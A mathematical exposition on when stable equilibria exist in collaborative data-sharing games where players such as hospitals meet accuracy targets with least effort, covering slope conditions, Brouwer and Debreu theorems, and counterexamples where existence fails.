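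To find that gain, suppose player j has taken t samples and takes another. It improves accuracy on point x only if it lands on x, which has probability q_jx, and nobody has seen x before. The chance of being right about x then rises from ½ to 1. Point x makes up a share q_ix of player i's cases, so player i's accuracy rises by

½ Σ_x q_ix q_jx (1 − q_jx)^t P_x,

where P_x is the probability that all the other players have missed x. Both (1 − q_jx)^t and P_x can only fall as efforts grow, so this model has diminishing returns and the two corners are enough.

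When nobody has taken a sample, both factors equal 1. The largest cross slope between i and j is therefore ½ Σ_x q_ix q_jx, which is at most ½. It is 0 if the two players have no points in common.

The smallest own slope is at the corner of stand-alone efforts, and it is positive as long as every target is below 1. A player can reach such a target while any given point still has some chance of being unseen, so one more sample always has some value. If the target is 1, a player who meets more than one point has no finite stand-alone effort, because the player can never be certain of having seen them all.

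### Two players and a target of 0.8

Suppose two players sample from the same two points, each drawn with probability ½, and both have an accuracy target of 0.8. The probability that a player misses a given point is 1 with no samples, ½ with one and ¼ with two. Accuracy is 1 minus half the product of the two players' miss probabilities.

A player acting alone has an accuracy of 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75 with one sample and 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875 with two. To reach 0.8, it needs 0.05 of the 0.125 that the second sample adds, a fraction of 0.4, so ϑ = 1.4 for both players. At this effort, the miss probability is 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.4, and the accuracy is 1 − ½ × 0.4 = 0.8.

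A player's miss probability falls by ½ per unit of effort between 0 and 1, and by ¼ per unit between 1 and 2. Half of this rate, multiplied by the other player's miss probability, is the slope of accuracy:

| Effort of the player who adds more | Slope if the other exerts 0 | Slope if the other exerts 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25 | ½ × ½ × 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Between 1 and 1.4 | ½ × ¼ × 1 = 0.125 | ½ × ¼ × 0.4 = 0.05 |

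Both players have the same accuracy because they share a model and face the same points, so the table covers both own and cross slopes. The largest cross slope, c₁ = 0.25, is 5 times the smallest own slope, c₂ = 0.05. The results are well-behaved, so a stable equilibrium exists.

Blum and colleagues show that in coverage problems the own slope is at least the gain from one whole sample beyond the corner. Here that sample takes a player from 1.4 to 2.4 and lowers its miss probability from 0.4 to 0.2, so the bound is ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. This is lower than the exact slope because part of the extra sample lies in the flatter stretch beyond 2. The bound is still enough to prove that an equilibrium exists, with a ratio of 6.25.

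Even a ratio of 5 overstates how strongly these players react, because it combines slopes from opposite corners of the box. When a player just meets its target, the product of the two miss probabilities is 0.4. Among such pairs of efforts, the player reacts most strongly when it exerts about 0.4 and the other exerts slightly less than 1. Its own slope is then 0.125 and the cross slope is 0.2, so its best response changes by 1.6 units for each unit change in the other's effort.

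Changing the scale can bring the bound closer to this. Players care only about whether they reach the target, so we can replace accuracy with any smoothly increasing function of it, as long as we convert the target too. If we use −ln(1 − accuracy), all slopes in this example lie between 0.5 and 1, and the ratio is 2.

### General learning problems

In most learning problems, labels are not independent, so one observation can determine several labels. For example, if every model under consideration gives two points the same label, seeing one of them is as good as seeing both. A neighbour's data can then make a player's own data completely redundant, in which case that player's own slope drops to 0.

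Blum and colleagues construct such a case with three players in a ring. All of a player's samples are the same point, which is one of two possibilities. A coin toss decides which of the two it is, and also determines the label of the next player's point. A single sample from player i therefore reveals the right label for player i and, by its location, the right label for the next player. It says nothing about the third player's label. If effort is the probability of taking one sample, player i's accuracy is 1 when it or the player before it samples, and ½ otherwise:

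u_i = 1 − ½(1 − θ_i)(1 − θ_(i−1)).

The own slope is ½(1 − θ_(i−1)), which is 0 when the previous player exerts effort 1, so the results are not well-behaved on the box from 0 to 1. They are well-behaved on a box from 0 to any C below 1, because the own slope is then at least ½(1 − C).

The target μ determines which box applies. A player alone has accuracy ½(1 + θ_i), so its stand-alone effort is 2μ − 1, which is 0.8 for a target of 0.9. At that target, the smallest own slope is 0.1 and the largest cross slope is 0.5, so the ratio of cross slope to own slope is 5. For a target of 0.99 the ratio is 50, and for a target of 1 there is no positive c₂, so the theorem no longer applies.

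### Kinks, curvature and symmetry

With lotteries between whole numbers, the slope of a player's result changes at every whole number of samples. It is enough that the slopes on both sides satisfy the bounds. The proof only requires that an increase of a in a player's own effort raises its result by at least c₂a, and that an increase of b in another player's effort raises it by between 0 and c₁b. Both inequalities follow from adding up the changes along the straight pieces on either side of each whole number. Jumps in response to another player's effort are not allowed, because no finite c₁ covers them.

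The condition also does not limit curvature. For example, the modified ring at the end of the first step's discussion of concavity is well-behaved, with a ratio of 10/0.1 = 100, even though its results are not concave in own effort.

Diminishing returns also do not imply concavity in everyone's efforts together. In the two-point example, accuracy is 0.75 when either player takes one sample and the other takes none. Halfway between these two lists of efforts, each player samples with probability ½, and accuracy is only 1 − ½ × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.72. A concave function would be at least 0.75 there. Bian and colleagues give a quadratic function that also has diminishing returns but curves upward when one quantity rises as the other falls.

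Help doesn't have to be mutual either. In the ring, player 1 helps player 2, but player 2 doesn't help player 1. Blum and colleagues assume a symmetric W when they compute equilibria of linear games, but their existence theorem doesn't require symmetry.

### Slopes from measurements

In practice nobody has a formula for u_i, so the usual substitute is a learning curve, which plots a model's error or accuracy against the amount of training data. These curves are less regular than theory often assumes. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured them for common classification methods on 72 curated datasets, with 25 repeated runs at each size. It calls a curve well-behaved if error never rises with more data and the improvements get steadily smaller. About 14% of the curves significantly violated this definition. Equilibrium doesn't require own slopes to shrink, so the second condition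 doesn't matter here. But error rose significantly somewhere on 11.1% of the curves, which means a negative own slope there, and 5.9% were almost flat.

The other curves don't establish a positive c₂, because a lower bound on the slope needs significant evidence in its favour, and Yan and colleagues count a curve as well-behaved whenever there is no significant evidence against it. Measurements can also miss changes in error between the chosen sizes. An earlier version of the database, with a quarter of the resolution, showed a significant rise on only 5.1% of curves.

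A learning curve for one player's data also covers only one edge of the box, where everyone else contributes nothing. With diminishing returns, own slopes are largest there. In the two-point example, the smallest own slope along that edge is 0.125, two and a half times the true c₂. A better estimate requires varying several players' data at once. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) does this to predict interactions between drugs and their biological targets. It fits performance as a function of several tasks' sample sizes, which takes much more computation.

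Procaccia and colleagues varied two players' data in a handwriting experiment, which they repeated with the lines of Hamlet and Iago. The own slope was larger than the cross slope, and increasing both players' data in fixed proportions helped both of them. This is only weak evidence that cross slopes are never negative, because a benefit from one player's data could offset harm from the other's.

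In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found that adding another hospital's records can cause such harm, making predictions worse at the original hospital. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), a study of three health systems, found that outside records helped most clearly where local data were scarce. It also notes that these records may be redundant or conflicting for a particular site. So a cross slope measured while a hospital has little data of its own may not keep its sign as that hospital labels more.

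## Why the conditions guarantee an equilibrium

Blum and colleagues prove their theorem by showing that the best-response map f has a fixed point in the box of stand-alone efforts. By Brouwer's theorem, such a point exists if f is continuous and maps the box into itself. The sign of the spillovers ensures that f maps the box into itself, and the bounds on the slopes ensure that f is continuous.

### The least sufficient effort

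Player i's best response to the others' efforts θ_−i is

f_i(θ) = min{x ≥ 0 : u_i(x, θ_−i) ≥ μ_i}.

For this definition to work, at least one effort must be sufficient to meet the target, and the sufficient efforts must have a smallest member. (The numbers greater than 0.5, for example, have no smallest member.)

The stand-alone effort ϑ_i is always sufficient. Since no cross slope is negative, contributions from the others cannot lower the result:

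u_i(ϑ_i, θ_−i) ≥ u_i(ϑ_i, 0) ≥ μ_i.

The assumption on the sign of the spillovers implies that f_i(θ) lies between 0 and ϑ_i for every player, so f maps the box into itself.

A smallest sufficient effort, f_i(θ), exists because the result has a finite slope in the player's own effort everywhere in the box, which makes it continuous in that effort. The limit of any convergent sequence of sufficient efforts is therefore also sufficient. Since the slope is positive, every higher effort in the player's range also meets the target, so the sufficient efforts form the interval from f_i(θ) to ϑ_i.

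In the three-player ring with w = 0.5 and a target of 1, each player's stand-alone effort is 1. If player 3 exerts 0.8, player 1 receives 0.4 units of help, so its sufficient efforts range from 0.6 to 1.

### How far a best response can move

Now let the others' efforts change from θ_−i to θ′_−i. Let ε be the total change, which is the sum of |θ′_j − θ_j| over all players j other than i. Write x for player i's best response before the change and x′ for its best response afterwards. The claim is that

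|x′ − x| ≤ (c₁/c₂)ε.

The idea is to start from the old best response, bound the harm the change can do, and calculate how much extra effort is sure to offset it. Let a = (c₁/c₂)ε be that extra effort, and suppose for now that x + a ≤ ϑ_i. The last column of the table shows the case of player 1 in the ring when player 3 cuts its effort from 0.8 to 0.6. There c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 1 and ε = 0.2, so a = 0.1.

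| Step | Hypothesis | In the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, x meets the target: u_i(x, θ_−i) ≥ μ_i | Definition of the best response | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| The change lowers the result by at most c₁ε: u_i(x, θ′_−i) ≥ μ_i − c₁ε | Cross slope at most c₁, and sign of spillovers | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Extra effort a raises it by at least c₂a: u_i(x + a, θ′_−i) ≥ μ_i − c₁ε + c₂a | Own slope at least c₂ | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 |
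| Since c₂a = c₁ε, the effort x + a meets the target, so x′ ≤ x + a | Definition of the best response | 0.7 ≤ 0.6 + 0.1 |

In the second step, the others' efforts change one at a time. If player j cuts its effort by b, player i's result falls by at most c₁b. If player j raises its effort, player i's result does not fall. Every intermediate list is still in the box, because each effort in it is either the old or the new one. The losses add up to at most c₁ε.

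The same argument with θ and θ′ swapped gives x ≤ x′ + a. Both inequalities hold, so the best response moves by at most a in either direction.

If one unit stands for 900 scans, hospital 3 has cut its labelling from 720 scans to 540, and hospital 1 responds by raising its own from 540 to 630. This increase is half of hospital 3's cut, which is the most the bound allows, so no constant smaller than c₁/c₂ would be correct for all well-behaved games.

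The second step also gives a slightly tighter bound. Only cuts in others' effort can make player i work more, so player i's best response rises by at most c₁/c₂ times the total of the cuts and, likewise, falls by at most c₁/c₂ times the total of the increases. If one player cuts effort by 0.2 while another raises it by 0.2, ε is 0.4, but player i's best response moves by at most 0.2 × c₁/c₂.

### The edge of the box

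The third step used the own slope up to x + a. If x + a is greater than ϑ_i, part of that range lies outside the box, where the own slope might be less than c₂ or even 0. The published proof does not treat this case, but the bound still holds without the third step. Because ϑ_i is always sufficient, the new best response x′ is at most ϑ_i, which is less than x + a.

Suppose that hospital 1's own scans are worthless to it beyond the first 900, so its result is min(θ₁, 1) + 0.5θ₃. Between 0 and 1, the slopes are the same as before. If player 3 cuts its effort from 0.1 to 0 and player 2 from 0.5 to 0.3, then ε = 0.3 and a = 0.15. Player 1's old best response was 0.95, so the compensating effort is 1.10. Moving from 0.95 to 1.10 adds only 0.05 to the result, less than the 0.15 claimed in the third step. But player 1's new best response is 1, only 0.05 above the old one and well within the bound.

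### Applying Brouwer's theorem

As ε shrinks to 0, (c₁/c₂)ε does too, so the best response has no jumps. Blum and colleagues write this argument for changes along a straight line in a fixed direction. It rules out all jumps because the same bound holds in every direction. Without a common bound, a function of several variables can be continuous along every line and still have jumps.

The box is also compact and convex, so all the hypotheses of Brouwer's theorem hold. There is therefore a list θ with f(θ) = θ, and this list is a stable equilibrium.

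The proof doesn't depend on how results curve, so the theorem for targets doesn't need the concavity that the theorem for net payoffs relies on.

### Continuity is enough

The constants c₁ and c₂ make the proof easy to follow, but existence doesn't depend on them. The following conditions are weaker. For each player i, let C_i be an upper limit on effort, and suppose that on the box of efforts from 0 to C_i

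- u_i is continuous in all efforts jointly,
- u_i strictly increases with player i's own effort, and
- the effort C_i meets player i's target whatever the others do within their own limits.

Under these conditions, a stable equilibrium exists. To prove this, we define player i's best response as before. By the third condition, this best response exists and is at most C_i. We still need to show that it is continuous.

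Let θ be any list, let x = f_i(θ), and let η be a small positive number. If x + η is at most the limit C_i, it gives a result strictly above the target, because x meets the target and the result strictly increases with effort. By continuity, the result at x + η stays above the target when the others' efforts change slightly, so the new best response is at most x + η. If x + η is greater than C_i, the new best response is below x + η because it cannot exceed C_i.

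If x − η is not negative, it misses the target, because x was the least sufficient effort. By continuity it still misses the target after a small enough change in the others' efforts, and so does every lower effort. The new best response is therefore above x − η. If x − η is negative, the new best response is above it because efforts cannot be negative. So a small enough change in the others' efforts moves the best response by no more than η, however small η is. The best response is therefore continuous, and an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem.

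Well-behaved results always satisfy these conditions with C_i = ϑ_i. The converse fails, for example, if a player in the ring benefits from the square root of its neighbour's effort:

u_i = θ_i + 0.5√θ_(i−1).

The cross slope grows without limit as the neighbour's effort approaches 0, so there is no finite c₁. With a target of 1, each player's best response is 1 − 0.5√θ_(i−1), which is continuous. The game has an equilibrium in which all three players exert effort of about 0.61.

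The argument used the strict increase only to show that slightly more effort than x gives a result above the target. A flat stretch exactly at the target can make the best response jump, but flat stretches at other levels of the result don't affect the argument. Suppose a ring player's accuracy stops improving once the player has 1.2 units of useful data, so that its result is min(θ_i + 0.5θ_(i−1), 1.2). When everyone exerts 1, the slope of each player's result in its own effort is 0, so the results are not well-behaved on the box. But with a target of 1, the players stop before the plateau, so their best responses and the equilibrium at 2/3 are the same as in the original ring.

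The third condition also allows some harmful spillovers, since another hospital's records can make predictions worse. Suppose each player in the ring loses 0.2 units of useful data for every unit its neighbour contributes, so that u_i = θ_i − 0.2θ_(i−1). With a target of 1, the best response is 1 + 0.2θ_(i−1). This exceeds the stand-alone effort of 1 whenever the neighbour contributes anything, so f no longer sends the original box into itself. If we raise the limit to 1.5, no player needs more than 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3, so f sends the larger box into itself. In equilibrium, each player contributes 1.25. In the hospital example, each hospital would label 1,125 scans instead of the 900 it would label alone.

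### What the constants add

Continuity guarantees that a small enough change by others causes only a small response, but it does not limit the size of the response relative to the change. In the square-root example, if the neighbour raises its effort from 0 to 0.01, the best response falls by 0.05, which is five times as much. If the rise is only to 0.0001, the best response falls by 0.005, which is fifty times as much, and no fixed multiple covers every case. With well-behaved results, the multiple is never more than c₁/c₂.

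Suppose a hospital must fix its labelling budget before it knows exactly what two others will contribute, and its forecast for each may be wrong by up to 50 scans, or 100 in total. If c₁/c₂ is 0.5, the hospital's budget differs from its true best response by at most 50 scans. A small enough ratio also makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that repeated best responses converge to it.

The lower bound c₂ also means that if a player lowers its target by m, its best response falls by at most m/c₂, because a larger cut would reduce its result by more than m. In the game with two players who sample from the same two points, the smallest own slope was 0.05, so lowering the target accuracy from 0.80 to 0.79 reduces a player's best response by at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 samples. For a player acting alone, the reduction would be only 0.08 samples, because its own slope is 0.125.

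### Debreu's theorem

The target game also fits an older and more general theorem. When hospital 3 labels fewer scans, some efforts that were sufficient for hospital 1 no longer are, so one player's choice restricts what another can do. *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem* (Debreu, 1952) covers games in which the other players' actions determine which actions a player may take, and may also affect its payoff. An equilibrium is a list of permitted actions, one for each player, at which no player has a better permitted action.

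Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, called such a model an abstract economy. They used it to prove that, under general conditions, some set of prices balances supply and demand in every market. Their restricted players are consumers, who must stay within a budget that depends on prices and firms' profits.

The target game takes this form if player i's permitted set is the interval of sufficient efforts, from f_i(θ) to ϑ_i, and its payoff is −θ_i, so that less effort is better. Player i's best permitted choice is then the lower end of the interval, f_i(θ), which is its best response in the target game. Debreu's equilibria are therefore exactly the stable equilibria.

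Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem*, state sufficient conditions in modern terms. Well-behaved results meet all of them:

| Condition | Why the target game meets it |
|---|---|
| Each player's full range of actions is compact and convex | The range is all efforts from 0 to ϑ_i |
| Payoffs are continuous, and quasi-concave in own action | The payoff −θ_i is a straight line in own effort |
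| The permitted set is never empty and always convex | It is an interval that contains ϑ_i |
| Limits of permitted actions are permitted (upper hemicontinuity) | Results are continuous, and a result exactly at the target is acceptable |
| After a small change by others, every action that was permitted has a permitted one close to it (lower hemicontinuity) | Raising effort by (c₁/c₂)ε, or to ϑ_i if that comes first, is enough |

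Dasgupta and Maskin consider the use of lower hemicontinuity the novel part of Debreu's proof. In the target game, lower hemicontinuity rules out a sudden loss of permitted efforts. Without it, an arbitrarily small cut in one player's effort could make a whole range of another player's efforts insufficient, and that other player's best response would jump to the top of the range.

Debreu's original theorem instead requires that the best payoff a player can obtain vary continuously with the others' actions. In the target game, that payoff is −f_i(θ), so the condition is that the best response is continuous. Debreu considered this condition awkward to apply because it concerns the payoff and the permitted set together. He therefore added a remark that a continuous payoff is enough if the permitted set varies continuously and its graph (the set of all combinations of others' actions and permitted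 replies) is compact.

For players who only want to meet a target with the least effort, the direct proof is simpler. Debreu's theorem is more useful when a player must meet a minimum standard but also weighs benefit against cost above it. For example, a regulator might require a certain accuracy before a hospital may use its model. In the ring with the logarithmic result 2 ln(1 + x_i) and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, each player chooses to have 1 unit of useful data. Suppose each player must now have at least 1.2 units, and effort can go up to 1.2 so that each can comply alone. The requirement binds, and each player's equilibrium effort rises from 2/3 to 0.8. A requirement of only 0.9 would not change the equilibrium.

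The theorem also covers players who choose several kinds of effort at once, such as labelling scans and cleaning patient records. Several combinations may then meet the target at the same lowest cost, so a player can have more than one best response and Brouwer's theorem no longer applies directly. The conditions in the table still guarantee an equilibrium. The permitted set is convex if the result is quasi-concave in the player's own efforts taken together.

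The set of best choices doesn't even have to be convex. Debreu's own version allows any set that can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Blagojević and Schütte (2025), in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, go further and require, roughly, only that the sets have no holes. In one of their examples, a player picks a point in the plane and wants to match another player's point in at least one coordinate. The first player's best choices form a cross, which is not convex but satisfies their condition. These extensions don't help when effort is a single number, because a set of numbers without gaps is an interval, which is already convex.

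### An equilibrium without a method for finding it

These conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium, but none is necessary. Suppose each player in the original ring receives a bonus of 0.1 units of useful data whenever its neighbour's effort exceeds 0.9. Each player's result now jumps when its neighbour's effort passes 0.9, and so does its best response. But the old equilibrium, in which everyone exerts 2/3, survives because nobody receives the bonus and no player can cut its effort and still meet its target. A violation rules out an equilibrium only if it removes every fixed point, so a failed check does not prove that there is no equilibrium.

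The equilibrium need not be unique either. If two players each need one unit of data in total and can use each other's data, every way of dividing the unit between them is a stable equilibrium. The results in this example are well-behaved, with c₁ = c₂ = 1.

Nor does the proof give a way to find an equilibrium, and in large games this can be very hard. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, studied networks in which help may flow in only one direction along a link, as it does in the ring. Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, describe a version of their problem in which each player's best response is

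max(0, 1 − the total effort of the players who help it).

This is a target game with linear results, a target of 1 and a weight of 1 on every link. The own slopes are 1 and the cross slopes are 0 or 1, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The equilibrium can be easy to find in small cases. If player 1 helps players 2 and 3 and there are no other links, player 1 must exert 1, and the other two exert 0.

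In general, however, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary finite game. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. As Akrami and Chaudhury note, Papadimitriou and Peng proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even for approximate solutions, in which each effort only has to be close to the best response. The permitted error shrinks no faster than a fixed power of the number of players.

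## How existence fails when effort is continuous

If a game has no equilibrium, then either some player has no best response, or the best-response map jumps over the point where it would have had a fixed point, or the map pushes efforts up without limit. Small changes to the three-player ring and similar games can cause each of these failures. Smoothing a payoff restores the equilibrium in some of these games but not in others, so the right repair depends on the cause.

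### A jump in a spillover

Suppose a hospital's scans are useless to the next hospital until there are enough of them to pass an audit, and are then worth a full unit. The audit requires half a unit of effort, or 450 scans. Each player in the ring has the result

u_i = θ_i + 1 if θ_(i−1) ≥ ½, and u_i = θ_i otherwise,

and a target of 1. If its neighbour exerts ½ or more, a player meets the target without any effort, so its best response is 0. If the neighbour exerts less, the player gets no help and must exert 1. In an equilibrium every effort would therefore be 0 or 1 and neighbours would have to alternate, which three players in a ring cannot do. Four players could, with efforts of 1, 0, 1 and 0.

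The slope in own effort is 1 everywhere, so the failure comes from the spillover. Making the help rise gradually restores existence. Suppose it rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the neighbour's effort goes from ½ − h/2 to ½ + h/2, where the width h is positive and at most 1. A neighbour who exerts ½ then provides ½ a unit of help. If all three players exert ½, each result is exactly 1, and no player can cut effort without falling below 1. This is therefore an equilibrium for every such h.

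A very narrow ramp makes this equilibrium fragile, because the ratio c₁/c₂ is 1/h. With h = 0.01, a hospital needs to label 900 scans itself if its neighbour labels 445, but none if its neighbour labels 455.

If a player's result instead jumps up as its own effort grows, this does not cause existence to fail, as long as the result takes the higher value at that point.

### An own effect that vanishes at the target

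In the smooth ring from Blum and colleagues, where a player's sample also reveals the next player's label, accuracy is

u_i = 1 − ½(1 − θ_i)(1 − θ_(i−1)).

There is no equilibrium when the target is 1, a case the existence theorem does not cover. Accuracy reaches 1 only if the player or its neighbour exerts 1, so the player's best response is 0 if the neighbour exerts 1, and 1 if the neighbour exerts anything less. Efforts would again have to alternate between 0 and 1, even though accuracy has no jump.

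A slightly lower target restores the equilibrium. For a target of 0.995, each player needs

(1 − θ_i)(1 − θ_(i−1)) ≤ 0.01.

If all efforts are equal, this holds exactly when 1 − θ is at most 0.1, so each player exerts 0.9. Any cut would push the product above 0.01. A player acting alone would have to exert 0.99. For a general target μ between ½ and 1, the equilibrium effort is 1 − √(2(1 − μ)), which approaches 1 as the target does. But when the target is exactly 1, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to exert 1, because any one player could drop to 0 and still meet the target.

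The same failure occurs if only the larger of two efforts counts, so that u_i is the maximum of θ_i and θ_(i−1). This fits a task that one good piece of work completes, such as finding a bug. For any positive target μ, a player does nothing if its neighbour exerts at least μ, and exerts μ otherwise. Lowering the target doesn't prevent the failure, because a player's own effort is useless whenever its neighbour exerts more.

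An equilibrium can be restored in this example by ensuring that each player's own effort always raises their result. If each player's result also includes 0.1θ_i, it rises by at least 0.1 per unit of their own effort. With a target of 1, there is then an equilibrium in which everyone exerts 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Each player would need the same effort to reach the target alone, so nobody saves any effort by taking part.

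### Harmful spillovers

Mildly harmful spillovers only call for a larger box of efforts, but stronger ones can leave no box that contains all best responses. Suppose each of two players loses w units of useful data for every unit the other contributes:

u₁ = θ₁ − wθ₂, u₂ = θ₂ − wθ₁.

With a target of 1, each player's best response is 1 plus w times the other's effort. If w = 0.5 and both players exert the same effort θ, then θ = 1 + 0.5θ, so each exerts 2, twice what it would exert alone.

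For w = 1, the two conditions are θ₁ = 1 + θ₂ and θ₂ = 1 + θ₁. Together they give θ₁ = 2 + θ₁, which is impossible. If both players start at 0 and repeatedly respond to each other's effort, their efforts rise to 1, 2, 3 and onward without limit. Yet the slopes are constant at 1 and −1, so results are continuous and no slope is large. The well-behaved condition fails only because the spillover is negative.

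A cap on effort would not restore existence, because no pair of efforts meets both players' targets. Player 1 needs θ₁ − θ₂ to be at least 1 and player 2 needs θ₂ − θ₁ to be at least 1, but the two differences add up to 0.

An equilibrium can be restored by weakening the harm. A box with upper limit C contains all best responses if 1 + wC ≤ C, and such a C exists only if the weight w is below 1. If the harm differs between the players, the product of their two weights must be below 1. For example, if player 1 loses 2 units for each unit player 2 contributes, and player 2 loses 0.25 for each unit player 1 contributes, the equilibrium efforts are 6 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2.

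### A fixed cost of taking part

Players who weigh benefit against cost may also face a fixed cost, such as the legal work a hospital must do before it can share any data. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, gives the example of a firm with a fixed cost of production. Its loss is close to the fixed cost when it produces almost nothing, and jumps to zero when it produces nothing.

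In the ring, let the net payoff be

2·min(1, θ_i + θ_(i−1)) − θ_i, minus F if θ_i is above 0.

Each unit of effort costs 1 to supply, and a player gains 2 from each unit that it or its neighbour supplies, until their total reaches 1. If the neighbour exerts x, a player that takes part therefore supplies the remaining 1 − x and gets 2 − (1 − x) − F = 1 + x − F, where F is the fixed cost of taking part. A player that stays out gets 2x. The player therefore takes part if x < 1 − F, stays out if x > 1 − F, and is indifferent if x = 1 − F.

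With F = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. If everyone exerts ½, each player gets 2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 but would get only 1 by staying out, so this is an equilibrium.

With F = 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.4. A player takes part only if its neighbour exerts at most 0.4, and it then exerts at least 0.6, so the next player stays out. The player after that gets no help and exerts 1. Participation would have to alternate, so there is no pure equilibrium. The same holds for every F strictly between ½ and 1. When F is at least 1, it is an equilibrium for nobody to take part.

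This game still has no equilibrium if the entry cost accrues evenly over the first 0.1 units of effort, which makes every payoff continuous but leaves all best responses the same. Existence fails because the payoff falls and then rises as effort increases, which violates quasi-concavity. With F = 0.6 and a neighbour contributing ½, a player gets 1 for staying out, about 0.4 for the smallest contributions and 0.9 for an effort of ½.

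A subsidy that brings the entry cost F down to ½ or less restores an equilibrium. So does letting players randomize. With F = 0.6, it is an equilibrium for each player to exert 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise stay out, because staying out yields 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 on average, exerting 1 yields 2 − 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and every other effort yields less.

An entry cost F does not change the effort of players who must meet a target regardless of cost. For example, if each player i needs θ_i + θ_(i−1) to be at least 1, everyone exerting effort ½ is a stable equilibrium for any F.

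### Missing end points

Sometimes a player has no best response because it can improve slightly on any choice it makes. One cause is a target that players can approach but not reach, such as perfect accuracy when θ units of data give an accuracy of 1 − 2^(−θ). Lowering the target to 0.99 fixes this, since about 6.6 units of data are then enough to reach it.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the requirement is a strict inequality. In the original ring with w = 0.5, suppose the result must exceed 1, not just reach it. Against a neighbour who exerts 2/3, any effort above 2/3 is sufficient, but there is no smallest such effort. Accepting a result of exactly 1 fixes this, as does requiring at least a specific higher result, such as 1.01.

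The third cause is a reward for any positive contribution, however small. *Incentivizing High-quality Content from Heterogeneous Users* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2014) studies websites that divide a fixed reward among users who post content. Each user chooses a quality between 0 and a personal maximum, and higher quality takes more effort. Under one rule, the K best contributors share the reward equally, and no pure equilibrium exists. If exactly K users contribute, each can lower their quality and keep their share, as long as the quality stays above 0. If fewer contribute, a non-contributor can gain by posting something of very low quality. If more than K contribute, those outside the top K get no reward for their effort and would do better not to contribute.

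A minimum quality keeps quality from falling towards 0, but with more than K users, an outsider may still displace someone who offers only the minimum by offering higher quality. Xia and colleagues find that an equilibrium exists if each user can only contribute at full quality or not at all. When the reward is large enough, the K most able users contribute, and nobody else can displace them.

If users instead share the reward in proportion to quality, an equilibrium exists even with continuous choices. Take two users, a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of quality. A user who contributes x when the other contributes y gets x/(x + y) − x, which is largest at x = √y − y. Setting x = y shows that each user contributes ¼ in equilibrium. The formula also has a fixed point at 0, but this is not an equilibrium, because either user could take the whole reward with a tiny contribution. A user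 whose opponent contributes 0 has no best response, because halving any positive contribution keeps the whole reward at half the cost.

To prove existence in general, Xia and colleagues require every player to contribute at least a small amount ε. Best responses are then continuous, so an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem. They then let ε shrink to 0 and show that the equilibria do not also shrink to 0 and that their limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

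### Stopping just short of a threshold

*Combinatorial Civic Crowdfunding with Budgeted Agents* (Damle, Padala and Gujar, 2022) studies a contribution game in which a payoff falls at a threshold. Residents pledge money towards public projects. If a project misses its funding goal, they get their money back plus a share of a bonus meant to discourage free riding, and larger pledges earn larger shares. The paper proves that there may be no equilibrium when budgets are uneven, even if the residents together have enough money to fund every project.

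An example with one project and two residents shows why an equilibrium may not exist. The project costs 1 and is worth 1 to each resident. Ann can pledge at most 0.2 and Ben at most 0.9. If the project fails, they divide a bonus of 1 in proportion to their pledges.

Suppose first that the pledges reach 1. Ben then pays at least 0.8, so his payoff is at most 0.2. If he instead pledges slightly too little to fund the project, it fails and he collects at least about 0.8 of the bonus. So no funded outcome is an equilibrium.

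Now suppose the pledges fall short. If Ann has pledged something, Ben can increase his share by raising his pledge toward the threshold, unless he has already pledged his full 0.9. In that case Ann is pledging less than 0.1, and she would gain by pledging enough to complete the project. If Ann has pledged nothing, any small pledge would earn her part of the bonus. So no unfunded outcome is an equilibrium either.

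As a remedy, Damle and colleagues propose requiring each resident's budget to cover the pledge at which funding and the bonus are equally attractive, which is ½ in this example. If both budgets do, then pledges of ½ each are an equilibrium. Each resident gets ½, and one who pledged less would collect less than half of the bonus.

### What Dasgupta and Maskin's theorems cover

Jumps in payoffs are common in economics, since the lowest price wins the customers and the highest bid wins the auction. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published two theorems for such games, which Reny sets out in his survey. The first is about pure strategies. It keeps the other requirements of the standard existence theorem but weakens continuity to two conditions:

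- A player's payoff at any list of strategies is at least as high as the payoffs that nearby lists approach (upper semicontinuity).
- The best payoff a player can obtain does not drop suddenly when the others change their strategies slightly.

Under these conditions, Kakutani's theorem still applies to the best responses. But Reny considers the theorem of little use in economic settings because the first condition often fails. For example, when two shops charge the same price and split the customers, each gets less than it would by slightly undercutting the other.

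The second theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium and doesn't require quasi-concavity. Its main conditions are, roughly, that

- a player loses almost nothing by spreading its choice over a small range around any strategy, whatever the others do,
- jumps occur only where players' choices coincide or stand in some other fixed relation, as in a tie, and
- the sum of all payoffs is upper semicontinuous.

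The third condition allows one player to lose at a jump if others gain at least as much. Dasgupta and Maskin's proof replaces each strategy set with a finite grid, so that a mixed equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, and then repeatedly refines the grid. The limits of these equilibria are equilibria of the original game.

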